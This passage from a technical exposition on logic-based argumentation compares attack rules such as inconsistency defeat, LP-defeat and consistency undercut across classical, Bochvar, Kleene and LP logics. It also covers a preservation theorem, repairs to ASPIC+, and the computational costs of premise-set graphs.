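Ordinary defeat also fits these logics badly, because it lets Mary's ¬p attack John's p even though both can hold unless someone has marked p as consistent (∘p). Arieli and Strasser therefore propose inconsistency defeat, in which an argument attacks another if its conclusion, together with some of the target's premises, entails everything. Under this rule, Mary's ¬p attacks an argument that assumes both p and ∘p, but not one that assumes only p. In a logic that has "and" and satisfies contraposition, the new rule is equivalent to ordinary defeat.

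They also describe three narrower rules, which differ in who has to vouch for p:

- The attacker assumes that p is consistent. An argument from p and ∘p to p attacks ¬p, and ¬p does not attack it.
- The attacker concludes that p is consistent. An argument from p and ∘p attacks ¬p only if its conclusion is p ∧ ∘p, not just p.
- The target assumes that p is consistent. Now ¬p attacks the argument from p and ∘p to p, which does not attack it in return.

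If an official certifies John's statement, the first rule lets that statement defeat Mary's, while the third exposes it to an attack from Mary that it would otherwise have avoided. So a designer has to decide whether a mark gives a statement authority or adds a claim that someone can dispute.

Arieli and Strasser's formal condition for the first rule does not produce the attack in their own example. It requires the attacker's conclusion and the target's premises to entail everything together, but here these are only p and ¬p, which do not entail everything without ∘p. Since ∘p is one of the attacker's premises, the condition would have to include those premises too.

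This first rule also gives a reason not to require minimal premises. That requirement would exclude the argument from p and ∘p to p, because p follows from p alone. But the argument can attack Mary's statement only because ∘p is among its premises.

### When conclusions carry over

To compare logics more generally, Arieli and Straßer consider attack rules that can depend on the attacker's premises and conclusion and on the target's premises, but not on the target's conclusion. These include defeat, undercut and consistency undercut, but not rebuttal.

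Under such rules, any two arguments with the same premises have the same attackers. A program can therefore replace all the arguments from one set of premises with a single node. One node attacks another if some argument from the first set attacks the arguments from the second. From {p, ¬p, r}, classical logic builds infinitely many arguments, including those that conclude r, ¬¬r and r ∨ s from r. The smaller graph has eight nodes, one for each subset of the three premises, and its extensions match those of the full graph. If the attack rules are undercut and consistency undercut, its grounded extension contains only the nodes for the empty set and {r}.

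Now take two logics, the first of which is weaker, so that every inference it allows is also valid in the second. Their attack rules correspond if they satisfy two conditions for every stock of premises:

1. If an argument A attacks B in the weaker system, some argument in the stronger system with the same premises as A also attacks B.
2. If A attacks B in the stronger system, some argument in the weaker system with the same premises as A satisfies the weaker system's condition for attacking B's premises.

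The second condition mentions only B's premises because B may not be valid in the weaker logic. Together, the conditions guarantee that the two systems have the same graph of premise sets, even though their sets of arguments differ.

The preservation theorem follows from this. If the weaker logic's attacks correspond to the stronger logic's, every extension of one system has a counterpart in the other that accepts the same sets of premises. Each extension contains all the arguments that can be built from those sets in its own logic. The theorem holds for complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics, and for several later ones.

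The stronger system accepts every claim that the weaker one accepts, whether the policy requires support in some extension, support in every extension or an argument that all extensions share. Conversely, the weaker system accepts a claim that the stronger one accepts if the accepted argument for it is also valid in the weaker logic. If the policy requires support in every extension, each extension must contain such an argument.

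Arieli and Straßer add that a reasoner can apply the stronger logic to the conclusions of an extension in the weaker system, and that the stronger system will accept the results. This is correct under the usual semantics if every attack targets a single premise. If an argument combines the premises of several accepted arguments, any attack on it must then target a premise of one of those arguments, so the extension already defends against it.

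Their statement does not always hold under plain defeat, which can target several premises at once. With plain defeat, the three-entry rota has a stable extension under classical logic that accepts each entry separately but no argument combining them. The three entries together classically entail every claim, but the system accepts no argument for an unrelated claim, such as one about the weather.

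### Staying on topic

Arieli and Straßer apply the theorem to three logics. The first is Bochvar's three-valued logic, in which a compound claim has the middle value whenever any part of it does. The philosopher Jc Beall reads this value as "off-topic". When the premises are consistent, a conclusion follows in Bochvar's logic exactly when it follows classically and contains no atoms that are absent from the premises. So p ∨ q does not follow from p.

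With direct defeat, this restriction can favour one side of a dispute. Suppose one report states that Ann and Ben attended a meeting (a ∧ b), and another states that Ann did not (¬a). The first report yields ¬¬a, so it attacks the second. In classical logic, ¬a yields ¬(a ∧ b), so the second report attacks back. In Bochvar's logic, ¬a does not yield ¬(a ∧ b), because ¬a contains no information about Ben, so the second report cannot attack back. The classical system therefore has two stable extensions, one for each report, but the Bochvar system has only one, which accepts a ∧ b.

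The remedy is a reductio attack, in which an argument with conclusion ψ attacks another if ψ, together with some of the target's premises, entails ¬ψ. An argument for ¬a can now attack a ∧ b, because ¬a and a ∧ b together entail ¬¬a. The rationale is that the attacking argument's conclusion is established and the target's premise would contradict it.

Bochvar's logic also needs an argument that attacks arguments with inconsistent premises. Like Kleene's, it has no theorems, so Arieli and Straßer add a constant T that is always true. Since p and ¬p entail everything, they entail ¬T. The argument for T therefore attacks every argument that has both p and ¬p as premises, much as the law of non-contradiction does in classical logic.

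With these two changes, reductio attacks in Bochvar's logic correspond to defeat in classical logic, and direct reductio corresponds to direct defeat. The same is true of Kleene's logic, which is stronger than Bochvar's and does allow the step from p to p ∨ q. A designer can therefore require arguments to stay on topic without changing which sets of premises the system accepts.

These two cases have limited bearing on whether argumentation needs a logic that tolerates contradictions, because in both logics p and ¬p together entail everything. They are weaker than classical logic in other ways, such as lacking the law of excluded middle. Only the third case uses a paraconsistent logic, LP, in which a contradiction does not entail everything.

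### Attack rules made for LP

For LP, Arieli and Straßer use the premises a ∨ b, ¬a and ¬b, which we can read as "Ann or Ben is on duty", "Ann is not on duty" and "Ben is not on duty". LP can derive ¬(a ∨ b) from ¬a and ¬b, but it cannot refute either ¬a or ¬b because it lacks disjunctive syllogism. Under direct defeat, the only stable extension therefore accepts ¬a and ¬b and rejects a ∨ b, which is as arbitrary as LP's result for the three-entry rota.

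The new rule, direct LP-defeat, has a weaker condition for attack. An argument attacks a premise φ if its conclusion entails, in LP, that φ is false or that one of the attacker's own premises is contradictory. LP cannot derive b from a ∨ b and ¬a, but it can derive that either b holds or one of those two premises is contradictory. Under the new rule, this is enough to attack ¬b. The system has three stable extensions, each of which leaves out one statement, as with classical logic.

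The rule recovers every classical attack. Suppose a set of premises classically refutes φ, and consider any LP assignment under which the premises hold.

1. If one of the premises has the value B (both true and false), it is contradictory, and the condition is met.
2. If the premises are all plainly true, they stay true however we replace B with T or F in their atoms.
3. By classical logic, φ is then false after every such replacement. So φ was not plainly true before, and ¬φ holds.

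Conversely, every LP-defeat is also a classical attack, because in classical logic none of the attacker's premises can be contradictory. Direct LP-defeat in LP therefore corresponds to direct defeat in classical logic, and the preservation theorem applies.

The two systems now accept the same sets of premises, but not all the same conclusions. One extension includes a ∨ b and ¬a. From these, it follows in the classical system that Ben is on duty, but in the LP system it still does not. Since the accepted premises are consistent, a reasoner can apply classical logic to them and reach the same conclusions as in the classical system. LP is then used only in an intermediate step.

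The new rule also has the serious side effect of letting John's and Mary's statements attack the forecast again, even though LP still does not derive ¬r from them. LP derives p ∧ ¬p from p and ¬p, which means that one of the attacker's premises is contradictory, and this satisfies the condition for attacking any premise. As a result, the system no longer accepts the forecast under grounded semantics.

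Consistency undercut fixes this. LP and classical logic have the same theorems, so the rule works the same way in both, and adding it to both systems preserves the correspondence. The table below shows the results for the two main examples.

| Base logic | Attack rules | Is the forecast in the grounded extension? | Which rota entry do the preferred extensions leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Direct defeat | No | A different one in each of three extensions |
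| Classical | Direct defeat and consistency undercut | Yes | A different one in each of three extensions |
| LP | Direct defeat | Yes | ¬(p ∧ q), in the only extension |
| LP | Direct LP-defeat | No | A different one in each of three extensions |
| LP | Direct LP-defeat and consistency undercut | Yes | A different one in each of three extensions |

If the attack rules stay fixed, the choice of logic changes what a system accepts. Most of the difference disappears when each logic has suitable attack rules, but this is because the rules for LP restore the classical standard of consistency in the attacks. Someone who chose LP to reject that standard has little reason to adopt those rules.

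Attacks can remove LP's advantages even without the new rules. In LP alone, the reports a ∧ b and ¬b ∧ c imply that Ann and Carla both attended (a ∧ c), and the contradiction affects only Ben. In an argument system based on LP, the two reports attack each other under ordinary direct defeat. Each extension includes one of them, as in the classical system, and none yields a ∧ c.

Arieli and Straßer adapt attack rules to new logics case by case, and leave the question of a general method to future research.

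### Would the new rules repair ASPIC+?

Grooters and Prakken took a counterexample from Priest with the entries a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c and ¬b ∨ ¬c. Nothing attacked any of these entries, so ASPIC+ with LP accepted both D ("at least one of a, b and c is contradictory") and ¬D.

Direct LP-defeat supplies the missing attacks. Any three of the entries classically refute the fourth, so in LP they entail that the fourth is false or that one of the three is contradictory. There are now four stable extensions, each leaving out one entry. LP can derive D only from all four entries together, because any three can be plainly true while D is plainly false, so no extension accepts D. Every extension accepts ¬D, which is a theorem, so the counterexample no longer arises.

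If this were the only attack rule, ASPIC+ would lose the benefit for which its designer chose LP, because a conflict between two premises p and ¬p would again lead to attacks on every unrelated premise. Plain LP-defeat would protect unrelated premises, because it lets the theorem ¬(p ∧ ¬p) attack p and ¬p together, but it would also allow extensions whose premises are jointly inconsistent. Combining direct LP-defeat with consistency undercut avoids both problems in this example.

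Adding these rules would require changing the definition of attack in ASPIC+, which compares the attacker's conclusion with a part of the target. LP-defeat also depends on the attacker's premises, but the contradiction in the original coffee example is between the conclusions of two defeasible rules, not among the premises. A suitable definition would have to check such conclusions for contradictions too, and consistency undercut would have to be able to target several of them jointly, as generalised rebuttal does in ASPIC⊖.

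The preservation theorem does not cover such a system because it applies only to arguments without defeasible rules or preferences. The new attacks let ASPIC+ challenge every member of an inconsistent set, including the weakest, as Dung and Thang's consistency proof requires. But showing that the closure and consistency postulates hold in full would require a separate proof.

### What a weaker logic saves

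One might still choose a weaker logic to save computation. However, the main practical result in Arieli and Straßer's paper, the finite graph of premise sets, is available for any base logic if the stock is finite and the attack rules do not depend on the target's conclusion. This guarantee is stronger than the one for ASPIC*, which is only that each argument has finitely many attackers. Earlier work by Amgoud, Besnard and Vesic also limited the number of attacks on each argument, but only for classical logic with particular attack rules and stable semantics.

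A finite graph can still be very large. A set of n premises has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 premises produce 1,048,576 nodes, and the program also has to work out the attacks between them. In *Argumentation Frameworks Induced by Assumption-based Argumentation*, Lehtonen, Rapberger and colleagues study how the size of such graphs relates to how hard it is to reason in assumption-based argumentation.

Classical systems with direct defeat translate into assumption-based argumentation. Arieli and Straßer prove that the graph of premise sets is the same as the graph of an assumption-based framework that has the premises as assumptions and the negation of each premise as its contrary. The translation also allows fixed premises, which arguments may use but not attack. It requires a logic that is explosive and obeys contraposition, so it does not apply directly to LP. But LP with direct LP-defeat has the same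 graph as classical logic with direct defeat, so the same assumption-based framework represents both.

#### Consistency and minimality checks

A program that allows inconsistent premises can use any proof it finds without first checking that the premises are consistent. To use consistency undercut against an argument, the program has to prove that some of the argument's premises cannot all be true. In classical logic, this is the same problem as checking them for consistency. The program can therefore postpone the check until it matters, but the check is no easier.

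Minimality checks add more work, but Arieli and Strasser prove them unnecessary if the attack rules meet two conditions. Removing superfluous premises from an attacker must not stop its attack, and adding premises to a target must not protect it. Requiring minimal premises then leaves the conclusions unchanged under complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics.

The result also holds for other ways of ranking sets of premises, such as by reliability, if the attack rules meet the corresponding conditions. Rules that depend on the attacker's premises can fail the first condition. For example, removing the superfluous premise ∘p from an argument with premises p and ∘p also removes its attack on ¬p. LP-defeat can fail the condition similarly, because removing one of the attacker's premises removes one of the claims that might be contradictory.

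#### Limited savings from the logic

Where the preservation theorem applies, the compact graph has exactly the same nodes and attacks under the weaker logic as under the stronger one. The weaker logic draws fewer conclusions from each node, but this does not shrink the graph because the graph does not list them separately.

Individual inferences are also no easier in the worst case. Since LP has the same theorems as classical logic, recognising a theorem is equally hard in both. In Kleene's and Bochvar's logics, premises entail an unrelated atom exactly when they are classically inconsistent, so any general method for testing entailment in either logic must also detect classical inconsistency.

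LP lets a program avoid the explosive arguments, but only under ordinary direct defeat. Direct LP-defeat loses this advantage because it lets two contradictory premises attack everything else. A designer who adopts LP for efficiency therefore has to accept different conclusions, such as the single extension for the three-entry rota. Adapting the rules to recover the classical results brings back the unwanted attacks.

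The 2020 and 2025 papers don't show how much time their approaches would save on a real database. Neither reports an implementation or running times, so their practical advantages are supported only by theorems and small examples.
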